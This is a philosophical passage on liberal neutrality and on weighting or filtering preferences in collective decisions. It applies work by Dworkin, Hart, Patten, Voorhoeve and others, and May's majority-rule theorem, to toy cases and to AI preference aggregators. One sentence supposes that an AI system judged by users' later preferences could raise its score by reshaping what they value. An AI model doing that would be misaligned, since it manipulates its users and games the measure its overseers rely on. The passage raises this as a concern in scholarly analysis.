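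Another reply extends Lowry's point about nation-building to Convivia, arguing that citizens who are not Buddhists can reasonably reject the policy because of the burden it places on them. Larmore's argument from respect seems to support this reply. But the defender would then be objecting to the policy's effects on non-Buddhists rather than to a judgment about Buddhism's worth. Tahzib calls this kind of defence a pyrrhic victory. If unequal effects or improper aims can make a justification non-neutral, the test no longer concerns only reasons.

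A defender could also accept that Convivia's policy is neutral in its justification but condemn it on other grounds, for instance that it gives non-Buddhists a lower public standing. This response is consistent and seems the best one, but the defender must then concede that a state can avoid every judgment about how people should live and still treat some of them as outsiders. Convivia therefore counts against the claim that neutrality consists only in the reasons for a policy. It does not count against the claim that reasons matter, since a state that established Buddhism as the true religion would give non-Buddhists a further complaint.

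### The banana and the pear

Some philosophers might deny that Convivia favors Buddhism at all. Tahzib discusses an analogy for this reply. Alf, who badly needs potassium, is in a locked room with a banana and a pear. He eats the banana, which shows only that he prefers potassium to no potassium, not that he prefers bananas to pears. Likewise, Convivia prefers Buddhism only as an effective means to public spirit, not as a way of life. On this reply, the policy is neutral, and the objection rests on a mistake about what the state prefers.

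Tahzib answers that the analogy assumes what it is supposed to prove. It treats a state as partial only if the state favors a conception of the good *as* a conception of the good, which already makes neutrality a matter of the state's reasons. Anyone who thinks effects can also make a policy partial will reject that assumption. Without it, we can say that Alf does prefer the banana, even if his reason is the potassium. Convivia likewise prefers Buddhism in one sense, because the effects of its policy are not neutral between religions, though in another sense it does not, because its reasons are neutral.

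Tahzib seems right that the analogy cannot settle what neutrality is. The analogy is also misleading because Alf owes the pear nothing, whereas Convivia's Muslims and atheists are citizens with a claim on the state. It is little comfort to them that the state chose Buddhism only because it was useful.

The analogy does suggest a way to check whether a reason is sincere. If Alf only wants potassium, he would take a potato instead of the banana. If Convivia's officials only want public spirit, they should be willing to establish Islam, or no religion, if that worked better. Officials who would refuse probably have another reason for choosing Buddhism. We can likewise ask whether the designer of the peace filter would exclude the town's mountaineers if counting their wishes caused as many quarrels.

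### Arneson's case for using judgments of the good

The Convivia objection is that neutrality of justification permits too much. Arneson objects instead that it rules out reasons a state ought to use. In *Liberal neutrality on the good: An Autopsy*, he rejects neutrality because he thinks a state has no good reason to set aside sound judgments about what makes people's lives go well.

This fits Arneson's wider view of justice. In *Description of Research*, he writes that he has always resisted theories on which a society could be just whether or not its members lead genuinely good lives. He thinks justice requires good lives, fairly distributed. He values freedoms and opportunities for what they lead to, and thinks we would have no duty to give someone an opportunity if we knew it would do no good to her or anyone else. On this view, if a state knows that heavy gambling ruins gamblers' lives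 but ignores this because it is a judgment about the good, it neglects what makes justice worth having.

The best liberal reply is that a judgment can be sound without giving anyone the authority to impose it. A doctor may be certain of a diagnosis and still have no right to operate on a patient who refuses. Larmore holds that a state that uses force needs a justification that reasonable citizens can accept from their different points of view, and that it is not enough for officials to be right.

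Nagel, in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, distinguishes impartiality between people from impartiality between their views of the good. An official who tries to promote everyone's good equally, using his own view of what is good for them, has only the first kind. Nagel thinks liberalism depends on a higher-order impartiality that would help people settle disagreements about what is good.

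Patten adds a reason for neutrality based on fairness, which he thinks does not apply to private individuals in the same way. Someone who gives her own money to an opera house takes nothing from anyone else, but a state pays for opera with taxes. If everyone already has a fair share of resources, those taxes reduce some citizens' opportunity to live by their own conceptions of the good in order to advance other people's. Patten considers this reason weighty but thinks other considerations can outweigh it.

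Arneson rejects the idea of respect that Larmore relies on. He holds that acting on a well-supported belief that a person is incompetent in some way is never in itself wrongfully disrespectful. Larmore also mentions William Galston's notion of respect, under which we respect someone by fully explaining our reasons to him, whether or not he can appreciate them. By that standard, a state could respect gamblers by telling them frankly why it was closing the casinos.

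A perfectionist can also point out that people disagree about respect and justice as well as the good life. If reasonable disagreement disqualifies judgments about gambling, it is unclear why it should not disqualify the principle of respect. Larmore answers that respect explains why citizens should seek agreement, so its authority cannot depend on their agreement. This makes his position consistent, but it does not show that respect must always come before helping people to live well. On this point he and Arneson start from different values.

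Larmore's reply is stronger where the state forces people to do things than where it offers advice, and it is especially strong against the worth filter. The 15 have to obey the town's decisions like everyone else, but the only reason they get for having no say is that their religion is worthless. Arneson would not find this decisive, because he denies that anyone has an intrinsic right to a democratic say. He would ask whether the filter led to better lives, fairly distributed. Even by that test, the designer would have to show more than that the religion is false. A person with a worthless religion can still know a lot about what makes her life go well, and a town that ignores her wishes may easily make her life worse.

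### What each filter's reason shows

The worth filter fails the test of justification because its designer's reason is a judgment about the faith's worth. The decline filter passes because its justification, that a town with fewer faiths is cheaper to run, implies nothing about which faiths are better. The peace filter also passes, because someone can want to stop quarrels without any view of the religion involved.

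Patten requires the reasons for a policy to be plausible and weighty as well as neutral. A small saving in the town's budget is hardly enough to justify ignoring 15 people, so the decline filter may fail a test of available justification that includes this requirement, even though its reason is neutral.

Whether the external-preference filter passes this test depends on why its designer adopted it. If she thinks people live better when they mind their own business than when they worry about their neighbors' souls, she has judged a conception of the good, and the filter fails. If she wants each person to count only once, as Dworkin did, the filter passes as long as that reason is itself neutral. The 15 may doubt that it is, because caring about how the whole town lives is part of their faith.

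These verdicts depend mainly on the designers' actual reasons. A test of available justification gives a different result for the worth filter, because the worth, decline and peace filters are the same rule. If preventing quarrels is a good enough reason for that rule in this town, all three designers can appeal to it, including the one who adopted the rule out of contempt.

For the same reason, nobody can tell from a filter's outputs whether it passes this test. An auditor could run every possible vote through these three filters and get identical results. She could distinguish them from the external-preference filter, because that filter also drops the wishes of residents who want a market only to make the devout get used to modern life. She would learn which rule the aggregator followed, but not why anyone chose it.

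A rule's outputs can sometimes discredit the reason given for it. If a designer claims to exclude all preferences about other people, but the aggregator still counts those residents' wish to change the devout, the claim does not explain the rule. Outputs cannot confirm a neutral reason, however, because a rule that fits it perfectly may also fit a non-neutral one. Grill notes that even a real breach of neutrality need not change a decision, since enough neutral reasons may support it anyway.

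An auditor who tests for available justification need not find out what the designers thought, but she needs facts that the outputs do not contain. She would have to know whether votes in the town lead to fights, whether the filter prevents those fights, and whether a less drastic rule would work as well. If she had only the votes, she would have to give Northtown and Southtown the same verdict, and she would be wrong about one of them under either version of the test.

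## Can discounting preferences about other people be neutral?

The designer of the external-preference filter says she uses it to make sure each resident of the Sunday market town counts once. Her filter passes the test of justification only if that reason is neutral and the filter follows from it. Dworkin thought it did follow. Some of his critics reply that the filter counts certain people less than once.

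### Dworkin's charge of double counting

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin contrasted external preferences with personal ones, which are preferences for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity. The same wish can be either kind. Chang repeats Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes Black applicants. A white applicant may favor the rule because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for Black people, which is an external one. External preferences need not be hostile. A white man who bears Black applicants no ill will but takes more pleasure in the success of white applicants also has one.

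Dworkin thought much of utilitarianism's appeal comes from treating everyone's wishes equally. He argued that external preferences corrupt this equality because, once they count, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends partly on how much others in his community like him or think well of the way he lives.

Suppose a village has one hall to give out on Friday evenings. Ten people want it for chess and 11 want it for a choir, and each would get 1 unit of satisfaction from having it. Four other villagers want nothing for themselves, but they like the chess players and would get 0.5 units each from seeing them have the hall. If only what people want for themselves counts, the choir wins by 11 to 10. If the four villagers' preferences count too, chess wins by 12 to 11. The singers then lose because the chess players have more friends, even though there are more singers and they want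 the hall just as much.

Dworkin called this a form of double counting. The phrase makes more sense applied to claims to the hall than to villagers, since no villager counts twice. A chess player's wish enters the total once as his own and again through his friends' pleasure. That pleasure adds 2 units to the 10 from the ten players' own wishes, so each player's wish contributes 1.2 units, while each singer's contributes 1.

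The result changes only because the four friends are partial. Suppose instead that each friend gets 0.05 units for every unit that any player or singer gets from the hall. Chess would still give each friend 0.5 units, but the choir would give each 0.55. The totals would then be 12 for chess and 13.2 for the choir. Their order stays the same because general goodwill multiplies both claims by 1.2, whereas favoritism multiplies only one.

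### Undercounting and half counting

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the charge of double counting in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979), reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992). He discussed Dworkin's case of people who don't swim but support building a pool for someone who does. Literal double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one, but in the pool case the swimmer's preference and his non-swimming neighbor's each count once. Hart thought that ignoring the neighbor's preference would be "undercounting", which is presumably just as bad.

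The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker had made a similar complaint in 1978. In a passage Chang quotes, he suggested that utilitarian equality suffers when we favor people who have only personal preferences, and that ignoring an external preference looks like "half counting."

In the village, the external-preference filter gives four of the 25 people no influence over the hall. Under this rule, a woman who spends her life on other people's needs has less say than a man who thinks only of himself. A defender could reply that the four were free to want the hall for themselves, but people do not choose what to care about in order to be counted.

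Chang finds Dworkin's phrase "double counting" question-begging. Counting an external preference looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided, on other grounds, that it should not count. Dworkin later said the phrase was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it." Hart wanted each person to count equally, while Dworkin wanted each person's claim to a good to count equally, whatever the neighbors thought of him. We cannot decide by arithmetic which kind of equality matters more.

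Hart also distinguished friendly external preferences from hostile ones. Suppose the four villagers don't care about chess but dislike the singers, and would each lose 0.5 units if the choir got the hall. The choir's total falls to 9 and chess wins by 10 to 9, the same margin as before. This time nobody has added support to anyone's claim, so there is no double counting even in the loose sense. Hart took Dworkin to be saying that the losers suffer because others despise their way of life, which amounts to treating them as inferiors. Hart replied that the fault would then be the contempt, not the fact that the preference is about other people. The friends who like chess players express no contempt for singers, but the filter drops their preferences too.

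Hart also did not accept that outvoting people on such grounds always shows contempt. A majority may think a practice sinful and forbid it, perhaps even out of concern for the people who engage in it, and still regard them as equals. The message to a minority that loses a fair vote can be just "You and your supporters are too few." Hart's example was England's 1967 reform of its law on homosexuality, which came after several defeats. He thought the disinterested support of liberal heterosexuals might have enabled the reformers to prevail over other heterosexuals who wanted to keep the ban. The defeated side could hardly complain that counting everyone's external preferences had treated it unequally.

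That is true, but the example also supports Dworkin. If only personal preferences had counted, gay men would probably have won much earlier, because few other people had personal preferences that the ban protected. Under the procedure Hart defends, they had to wait until enough people approved of their freedom.

Hart thought that some liberties are too important to depend on numbers at all, and that personal preferences can also threaten them. People may want to suppress free speech because they fear for their own prosperity or security. In the Sunday market town, the 40 residents who want quiet could vote to silence the faith's church bells, and all 40 preferences would pass the external-preference filter. The filter can keep residents' opinions of a religion out of the vote, but it does not secure freedom of worship.

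### The neutral utilitarian and the Nazi

Dworkin gave a different argument in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). He imagined a "neutral utilitarian" who tries to satisfy people's preferences without judging them, and asked what this person should do about a Nazi. In the passages Chang quotes, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight.
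2. The Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are.
3. These views contradict each other, so a utilitarian must think the Nazi's view is wrong.
4. A utilitarian should therefore want officials to defeat the Nazi's preference, and cannot be neutral toward it.

The Nazi's preference differs from a taste for chess because it is a theory about how much people's preferences should count. Dworkin says this theory is on the same level as utilitarianism.

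Chang objects that the last step does not follow. A utilitarian can think a political theory false, try to talk people out of it, and still believe that their preferences count while they hold it. An election official does something similar when she counts votes for a party she considers dangerous. Chang's own example is the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who reject fairness as a standard for judging policy but would count people's taste for fairness like any other taste. Their position is consistent, though it may be unattractive.

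Chang does find it awkward that a utilitarian who counts political preferences must base his decisions partly on public opinion. He may have to make some people's lives worse for the sake of a theory he believes is false, simply because it is popular. The philosopher Bernard Williams likewise suggested that utilitarians should ignore distress that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. These are good reasons for a utilitarian to want a filter, but they don't show that he contradicts himself without one.

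Chang's other objection is that the argument excludes far too many preferences. John Rawls's theory of justice also competes with utilitarianism, so a utilitarian who followed Dworkin would have to ignore preferences based on it. Suppose the four villagers favor the chess players because they believe that people with the least should come first, and the choir already has a church to use while the chess players have nowhere to meet. Their belief competes with the principle of maximizing total satisfaction, so Dworkin's argument would exclude it along with the Nazi's racism.

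Baker proposed a narrower rule, which excludes external preferences only when they deny people's equal worth. It would count the egalitarian villagers' preferences, and probably also those of the 15 believers in the Sunday market town, who think Sunday trade is wrong for everybody, including themselves. But it would also count many preferences that Dworkin wanted to exclude. Chang cites the legal scholar Larry Alexander, who notes that someone can believe it is immoral for women to do certain jobs without believing that women are worth less than men. Baker's rule would count that person's wish to keep women out of those jobs.

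The argument about the Nazi openly favors utilitarianism over its rivals. This need not violate neutrality as Patten defines it, because a theory about how much people's preferences should count is not a conception of the good. It is harder to reconcile with Larmore's test, which requires a state to have reasons that reasonable citizens can share, because many reasonable citizens are not utilitarians.

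### Chang's revision

Chang keeps the external-preference filter but gives it a different basis. He thinks utilitarianism rests on equal concern for everybody, and that an impartial observer committed to equal concern would refuse to count an interest that consists in caring about some people more than others. This explains why the filter should drop the preferences of the chess players' friends, whose fondness is partial. The argument about the Nazi does not apply to them because they have no political theory.

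Not everyone agrees that equal concern is the idea behind utilitarianism. The philosopher Eric Rakowski considered the alternative that moral principles are justified if self-interested people would choose them without knowing their own desires and abilities. Such people might want their external preferences to count, in case they turned out to have strong ones. Rakowski therefore suggested that a utilitarian who excludes external preferences gives up the theory's motivating idea. Chang answers that nobody has to start from that hypothetical choice. His defense of the filter should convince people who already start from equal concern, but it gives others little reason to start there.

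Chang also thinks Dworkin excluded too much. Dworkin would have excluded even preferences about a person's own life if they depended on views about other people. He gave the example of someone who wants less of a good on condition that others will have more of it, and called this preference "parasitic" on a moral or political theory.

Discounting such preferences has odd consequences. Suppose an environmentalist gives up an hour of leisure worth 2 units to sort her trash, and gets 3 units of satisfaction from acting on her convictions. A planner who ignores those 3 units counts only a loss of 2, and so has a reason to stop her. Kaplow and Shavell make the same point about an opera singer who would not perform for the money alone but loves to please an audience. If her pleasure in pleasing others does not count, she should not be allowed to sing. Chang assumes Dworkin did not intend such results,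 but thinks they follow from what Dworkin wrote. Chang also quotes the economist Michael Hanemann, who observed that no economist estimating the demand for fish before Vatican II proposed leaving out Catholics because they ate it from a sense of duty.

Chang therefore counts preferences about one's own life even when they have moral, political or religious roots. He excludes such preferences only when they concern how other people should live. Pornography is a useful test. *Is There a Right to Pornography?* by Dworkin treats it as a case of an old liberal problem, how far people should have the right to do the wrong thing. On Chang's view, a man's moral preference not to see pornography in the street counts in favor of restricting public displays, but his wish that nobody look at it in private does not count.

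This revision can change the result in the Sunday market town. Suppose six of the 15 believers also want to walk to their service without passing market stalls, because they want their own Sabbath to be free of commerce. This preference is religious, but it is about their own day. If each of the six counts as much as anyone else, the market loses 45 to 46. A designer who excluded the preference because it is religious would reverse the result, even though the six want much the same thing as the residents who want quiet.

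Personal and external preferences are also hard to tell apart. One of the 15 might say he wants to live in a town that rests on the Sabbath, and that this would be a good in his own life. Chang notes that Dworkin never specified what counts as a good. If the satisfaction of external preferences counts, then every external preference is also a personal one, and the filter would remove nothing. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have meant something narrower, perhaps only a person's own sensory or physical experiences.

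The narrower definition settles the Sunday case, because the 40 would hear the market and the 15 would not. But it implies that noise can make someone's life worse while the loss of a shared holy day cannot. A designer who adopts it for that reason has judged what can make a life go well, and neutrality of justification is supposed to rule out such judgments.

### Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences

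Like Dworkin, the economist John Harsanyi wanted to base social utility on personal preferences alone, but he counted concern for one's family, friends and associates as personal. He saw nothing wrong with caring more about them than about strangers. He excluded people's moral preferences and what he called antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

Harsanyi argued that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill toward other people. Goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt someone else out of spite. In Harsanyi's view, a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered.

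In the village, Harsanyi's rule distinguishes two cases that Dworkin's rule treats alike. If the four villagers favor chess because they like the players, Harsanyi counts their preferences and chess wins by 12 to 11. If they oppose the choir out of malice, he excludes their preferences and the choir wins by 11 to 10. This fits Hart's view that the fault in a preference lies in its content. In the Sunday market town, both rules exclude the preferences of the 15 who object to Sunday trade, because their objection is a moral preference and Harsanyi excludes those too.

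Harsanyi's rule does not imply that people's concern for friends and relatives is worthless, but it does not answer Dworkin's original complaint, since the singers still lose because they have fewer friends. It also requires the designer to identify people's motives. A resident who opposes a tax cut for the rich may be envious or may think the cut unfair, and the designer cannot tell which from a ballot. Chang reports that by 1988 Harsanyi had moved closer to Dworkin, accepting that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

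### Correcting preferences instead of excluding them

Some filters change preferences before counting them. Under Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for him. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, de Vita reads this principle as expressing an ideal of neutrality. He imagines an official who has one basket of goods to give to either of two people in similar circumstances, one of whom tends to drink. Under the principle, the official may not choose the sober one on the ground that temperance is better than drunkenness.

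People sometimes want things by mistake, so Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences, which a person's behavior reveals, from true preferences, which the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. He wanted social utility to depend on true preferences.

Arneson, who later rejected neutrality, developed a similar theory of welfare in several 1990 essays. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, describes it as the view that a person's welfare is the degree to which she gets what she would want for herself after ideal deliberation, in which she has full relevant information, thinks calmly and clearly, and makes no errors of reasoning. Because the theory counts only what people want for themselves, it also drops most external preferences.

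A filter based on this theory can give a different result from one that only excludes preferences. If the filter only drops the objections of the 15, the Sunday market wins by 45 to 40. Suppose three of its supporters want it only because they wrongly expect cheap bread, and would prefer a quiet Sunday if they knew the bread would be expensive. If the filter also corrects their preferences, the market loses by 42 to 43.

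The theory looks neutral because it contains no list of worthwhile activities. Arneson calls the good an "empty basket" that each person fills according to her own considered evaluations. The state does not have to decide whether chess is better than singing. It corrects the three bread buyers' mistake about prices without trying to change their view of what matters in life.

Arneson keeps to this restraint even when discussing hard drugs, where he never assumes that employment is part of a good life. The legal scholar John Kaplan thought heroin's incompatibility with steady work was a good reason to prohibit it. Arneson replies that this is a good reason only if nobody in modern society would, on reflection, choose a life that ruled out steady employment. If a particular person would never choose such a life, the theory gives a reason to restrict her liberty to fall into it. A ban for everyone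 is harder to justify, because it may be unfair to people who would choose such a life.

De Vita suspects that appealing to people's true preferences allows paternalism to return. An official may begin with the policy he prefers and then assume that people would want it if they thought properly. Nobody can check this by observation, since nobody ever deliberates ideally. An AI aggregator that acted on what its users would want if they knew more would also have to guess, and its designers would struggle to show that the guesses were right.

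Religion makes the problem worse. Suppose a designer is sure that God does not exist and includes this among the facts a fully informed person would know. The six believers' wish for a Sabbath without market stalls would then disappear, along with much else that they want for themselves. The designer could say that he had only corrected a factual mistake, but the effect on them would be much the same as under a filter that dismissed their faith as superstition. He could avoid this by correcting only mistakes that citizens of every outlook would recognize, such as a wrong belief about the price of bread. The theory seems to need that restriction to be neutral, but accepting it means giving up full information as the standard.

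Correction may also leave unchanged some preferences that deserve less trust. De Vita describes a boy in northeastern Brazil who has to work and cannot go to school. He and his parents may well rank more income above schooling. They need not be misinformed, because the ranking may be sensible for a family as poor as theirs. But it may reflect the choices open to them more than their idea of a good life, and they might rank schooling higher if their circumstances changed.

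### The artist and the banker

Voorhoeve's objection applies even when everyone is fully informed. People care about which preferences they have, and they can change their minds about which ones are worth having. Someone committed to ending world poverty also wants to go on caring about it. She would probably refuse a pill that made her indifferent to poverty and perfectly content.

Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences from extended ones. Limited preferences rank situations while a person's way of evaluating them stays fixed. Extended preferences also rank ways of evaluating, so someone can prefer being an artist who loves art to being a banker who loves banking.

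Paul is a struggling artist. By his present extended preferences, the best possible outcome is to be a successful artist with an artist's preferences, which scores 1. The worst is to be a struggling artist with a banker's preferences, which scores 0. Voorhoeve uses lotteries to set the scores in between. Paul would be indifferent between his present life and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of the best outcome and a 20 percent chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. By the same method, life as a successful banker with a banker's preferences scores only 0.3. But if Paul became that banker, his extended preferences would change, and he would then give the same life a score of 1.

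Measuring Paul's welfare by his preferences requires choosing which of these scores to use. If each life gets the score Paul would give it while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. Anything that helps him become a banker then counts as good for him, even though he now dreads the change. If each life gets the score he would give it now, becoming a banker lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But after the change, his welfare would still be measured by values he no longer holds, and turning him back into an artist against his will would count as good for him.

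A compromise that weights each set of preferences by how long Paul holds it has both faults. If he spent 30 years as an artist and the next 10 as a banker, the compromise could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would do him good even though he saw no value in them. Voorhoeve assumes that Paul's change in preferences did not result from coercion, oppression or damage to his reasoning, so nobody can resolve the conflict by discrediting one set.

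The difficulty arises only when extended preferences change. Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, then loses her taste for fish and comes to prefer steak. She has always ranked lives by how much pleasure they contain, and by that same standard steak is now the better dinner. A measure based on preferences therefore works better for people who care only about pleasure than for people who are committed to particular values.

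The need to choose between people's present and later preferences counts against the neutrality of the empty basket. Using present preferences favors the outlooks people already have, while using later ones favors whichever outlook they are likely to drift toward, especially if it is easy to satisfy. Suppose that after a year of Sunday markets, most of the residents who now want quiet would come to enjoy the stalls. Whether their preferences count for or against the market depends on whether the designer uses those they have now or those they would have a year later, and more information about the market will not settle which to use. The choice is especially important for an AI system whose answers can change what its users value, because if it is judged by their later preferences, it can score better by making them easier to please.

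Voorhoeve's alternative is a public list of goods that people with different values can recognize as important, such as health, leisure, wealth, time with family and friends, and success in one's main projects. It would also include the conditions people need to maintain or develop the values they want to have. Critics usually object that such lists apply the same weights to everyone, and so do not fully respect each person's own view of her good. Voorhoeve answers that once preferences can change, no measure based on them fully respects that view either. But some people may still question items on the list, as a monk who has taken a vow of poverty might question wealth.

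### Whom the external-preference filter burdens

The external-preference filter avoids Voorhoeve's objection because it does not try to improve anybody's preferences. It also names no faith. But it burdens only outlooks that include views about how other people should live. It does not burden mountaineers, because mountaineering requires nothing of people who stay at home. If two religions keep the same Sabbath, but one asks only its own members to rest while the other holds that the whole town should, all the first group's wishes about Sunday can count, but the filter drops the second group's wish that everyone else rest. The filter can also burden secular outlooks, such as those of vegetarians who think nobody should eat meat, or residents who want the devout to get used to modern life.

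A liberal who wants other people to be free to trade on Sundays also has an external preference, and the filter drops it. But he loses much less than the believers do, because when only personal preferences count, people with no personal stake in an activity have no say in whether others may engage in it, which is roughly what he wanted. The believers lose their say and also have to live with a rule that follows from the liberal's view of politics.

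This does not mean that the designer has judged their faith. Dworkin's complaint about unequal chances applies to the town, where the 45 who want the market would lose only because 15 others disapprove of Sunday trade. The designer can want to prevent that without taking a view on whether keeping the Sabbath is worthwhile. The argument about the Nazi supports the designer much less, because the 15 need not deny that the traders' preferences deserve equal weight.

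The designer still needs a premise about what equal concern requires. Chang holds that imposing a moral view on people against their will violates equal concern, whereas Hart thought a majority could impose such a view and still regard those people as equals. If the designer sides with Chang, she can be neutral about whether the Sabbath is worth keeping, but she has to take a position on whether keeping it is a matter for the whole town.

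## Neutrality of treatment and equal weight

People can ask whether the external-preference filter itself treats rival conceptions of the good equally, whatever the designer's reasons for it. Patten calls this kind of equality "neutrality of treatment" and proposes it as the way to resolve a dilemma.

If we judge neutrality by the intentions behind a policy, too many policies count as neutral, including a state religion that officials establish only to make the state seem more legitimate. If we judge it by effects, almost no policy counts as neutral, because even freedom of speech makes it harder for dull ways of life to keep their followers. Patten wants a test that the state religion fails and freedom of speech passes.

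In his formula for policymaking, a state with intentions *I* adopts a policy *P*, which it can expect to have effects *E*. He looks for neutrality in *P*, whereas most philosophers had looked for it in *I* or *E*. By his test, a state is not neutral if its policies accommodate one conception of the good more than another. A policy accommodates a conception if the state can expect the policy, together with whatever else success requires, to make that conception more successful.

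### Equal inputs and equal results

Patten distinguishes neutrality of treatment from neutrality of effect, although the definition of neutrality of treatment mentions expected success. He gives the case of a philanthropist dividing money between two worthy projects, who could aim for equal success or give equal amounts. Suppose she has $100,000 and one project costs three times as much to complete as the other. Equal success then requires $75,000 for the expensive project and $25,000 for the cheap one, while equal treatment means $50,000 each. Money is useful to the projects only because of the results it tends to produce, but she can give equal amounts without knowing what those results will be.

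A state can treat conceptions of the good unequally in a measurable way. Suppose it taxes the goods that one way of life requires at 15 percent and those that a rival way of life requires at 25 percent. Patten says the policy is less accommodating of the rival, even if no official thinks the rival is inferior and the rival never loses a follower.

Equal treatment can also have very unequal results. Suppose a local authority has always banned team sports on a field, but now lets any group sign up to play whatever it likes. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket. The softball players can now play, while the cricketers have the same right to the field but still can't find enough players. In Patten's terms, the authority has accommodated both sports equally, even though softball has become much easier to play and cricket hardly any easier.

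Money, tax rates and rights of access are easy to compare, but states also do things that have no obvious unit. Patten describes three strategies for treating conceptions equally:

- **Privatization.** The state keeps out of the goods and activities that matter only to some conceptions, and applies general rules to everyone. Basic liberties, the separation of church and state, and markets all work this way.
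- **Generic entanglement.** The state provides things that people can use whatever their conception of the good. A fire brigade that protects a synagogue does not favor Judaism if it protects every other building too. Schools and hospitals are less pure examples.
- **Evenhandedness.** The state supports particular activities but gives comparable support to their rivals. A town that builds a skateboard park also tries to provide skating rinks, swimming pools and squash courts.

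The Sunday market town could use any of these. It could let private landowners hold markets on whatever days they choose, or provide only services that every resident wants, such as street lighting. It could also hold the market on some Sundays and keep others free of trade. An AI system answering a grieving user could likewise ask which kind of reply she wants, give practical information that suits believers and unbelievers alike, or offer both a religious and a secular reply.

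### Fair opportunity for self-determination

Patten begins his defense of the test with Rawls's remarks on taxation. Suppose citizens already have just shares of income and wealth, and some want an extra public good that justice does not require. Rawls thought each citizen should then pay in proportion to the benefit she receives. Otherwise the state forces some people to pay for what others happen to like.

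A town breaks this rule if it uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse stadium and builds nothing comparable for anyone else. Patten argues that many taxpayers have other aims and need their money to pursue them, even if, as officials might say, anyone is free to take up lacrosse. The stadium therefore damages these taxpayers' interest in self-determination, which he defines as the ability to pursue and fulfill the conception of the good that a person actually holds.

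Rawls's rule does not cover every unfair policy. Suppose the town funds its schools by taxing lacrosse tickets, because fans are keen enough to keep buying them. Schools are essential to justice, so the rule about extra public goods does not apply. But it still seems unfair to make lacrosse fans pay a special share of the cost. Patten argues that this is unfair because the tax denies them a fair opportunity for self-determination. An income tax also leaves people with less to spend on their aims, but it does not single out one pursuit.

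He uses the same idea against perfectionism, even assuming that officials know which lives are best. Some people will not respond to a policy that encourages better ways of life. They still pay for it, and as others leave, their own way of life becomes more expensive and its institutions weaken. This matters because people seldom benefit from activities they see no value in, and because autonomy includes directing one's life by one's own values.

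Patten thinks other reasons can outweigh fair opportunity, so he would let a state pay a very small subsidy that saved opera from disappearing, although this is slightly unfair to people who dislike opera. The decision depends on how much the policy reduces people's opportunities, how important its goal is, and whether the state could reach that goal neutrally. Religious commitments deserve particular protection, so a state should deny people a fair opportunity to fulfill them only when this is the least burdensome way to achieve a compelling goal. By that standard, the peace filter could be justified only if milder measures, such as a rule against shouting at meetings, would not stop the quarrels.

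An egalitarian might object that equal treatment is not enough. If people should be able to live by their own values, it seems odd for the state to stand by while some of them fail, just as it would be odd to claim neutrality while watching a bully beat up a weakling. Patten answers that few people would accuse the local authority of taking sides against cricket, but he admits that this does not settle the matter. His test assumes a view of justice in which the state owes people fair shares of resources. Anyone who thinks the state owes people equal welfare has reason to reject both that view and the test.

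### A preference's weight as the input

In an aggregator, the obvious input is the weight given to each preference. Giving every preference a weight of 1 is like giving each project the same amount of money. The resulting decision will still suit some people better than others, as it will under almost any default.

A discount can also be unequal treatment when it doesn't change the outcome. For example, giving the 15 religious objectors to the Sunday market a weight of one half leaves the result of the vote the same, but the town has still given each of them half as much input as their neighbors. In the same way, the higher tax is unequal treatment even if the way of life loses no followers.

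Equal treatment of conceptions could mean giving each conception the same total weight or giving each person the same weight. In *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy*, Patten faces a similar choice about languages, and he rejects equal resources per language in favor of equal resources per speaker. Helder De Schutter had objected that Slovene speakers are only 0.5 percent of the European Union's population, so the per-speaker view would require covering up the Slovene name on the European Parliament's sign 99.5 percent of the time. Patten replies that Slovene speakers can have their sign all the time if their share of resources pays for it. In a vote, equal shares per person would give a faith with 15 members a total weight of 15.

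People's convictions change, so a fair count at one time may be out of date later. Patten's *Equal Recognition* (2015) discusses a group that takes up worship on Tuesdays in a society that set its days off before anyone worshipped then. Jonathan Quong argued that the old arrangements were fair when the group formed its preferences, so its members should bear the burden. Patten thinks conditions must be fair when the group makes its claim. In his view, society should update its rules as a market responds to new demand, though the worshippers may not ask for more than their numbers justify. An aggregator that relied on a ten-year-old survey could therefore treat new outlooks unfairly even if it had weighted every answer equally.

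Equal weights also don't guarantee that the resulting policy accommodates everyone equally. Suppose a town votes on which of two churches to make official, and the larger congregation wins by 60 to 40. Each resident's vote counted equally, but the town now officially favors one church over the other. A similar problem arises with language models. Halpern and colleagues point out that people judge alignment by how the trained model behaves, so weighting raters equally is only part of treating users equally.

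### Anonymity and neutrality in voting theory

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has its own conditions of equal treatment. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) used two of them to characterize majority rule. Anonymity means that exchanging two people's ballots never changes the result. Neutrality, in May's sense, means that the options' names do not matter, so if everybody reverses their ballot, the result is reversed too.

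Let *d*ᵢ be 1 if person *i* wants the market, −1 if she opposes it and 0 if she is indifferent. Under majority rule the market wins if the sum of all the *d*ᵢ is above 0, loses if it is below 0, and ties at exactly 0. May proved that with two options this is the only rule that

1. gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of ballots;
2. satisfies anonymity;
3. satisfies neutrality;
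4. responds positively, meaning that if an option is winning or tied and one person moves toward it while nobody else changes, it wins.

*Theory May*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, is a computer-checked version of a more general result by Amartya Sen. It calls these conditions natural for unbiased decisions. They are natural, but they do not amount to liberal neutrality.

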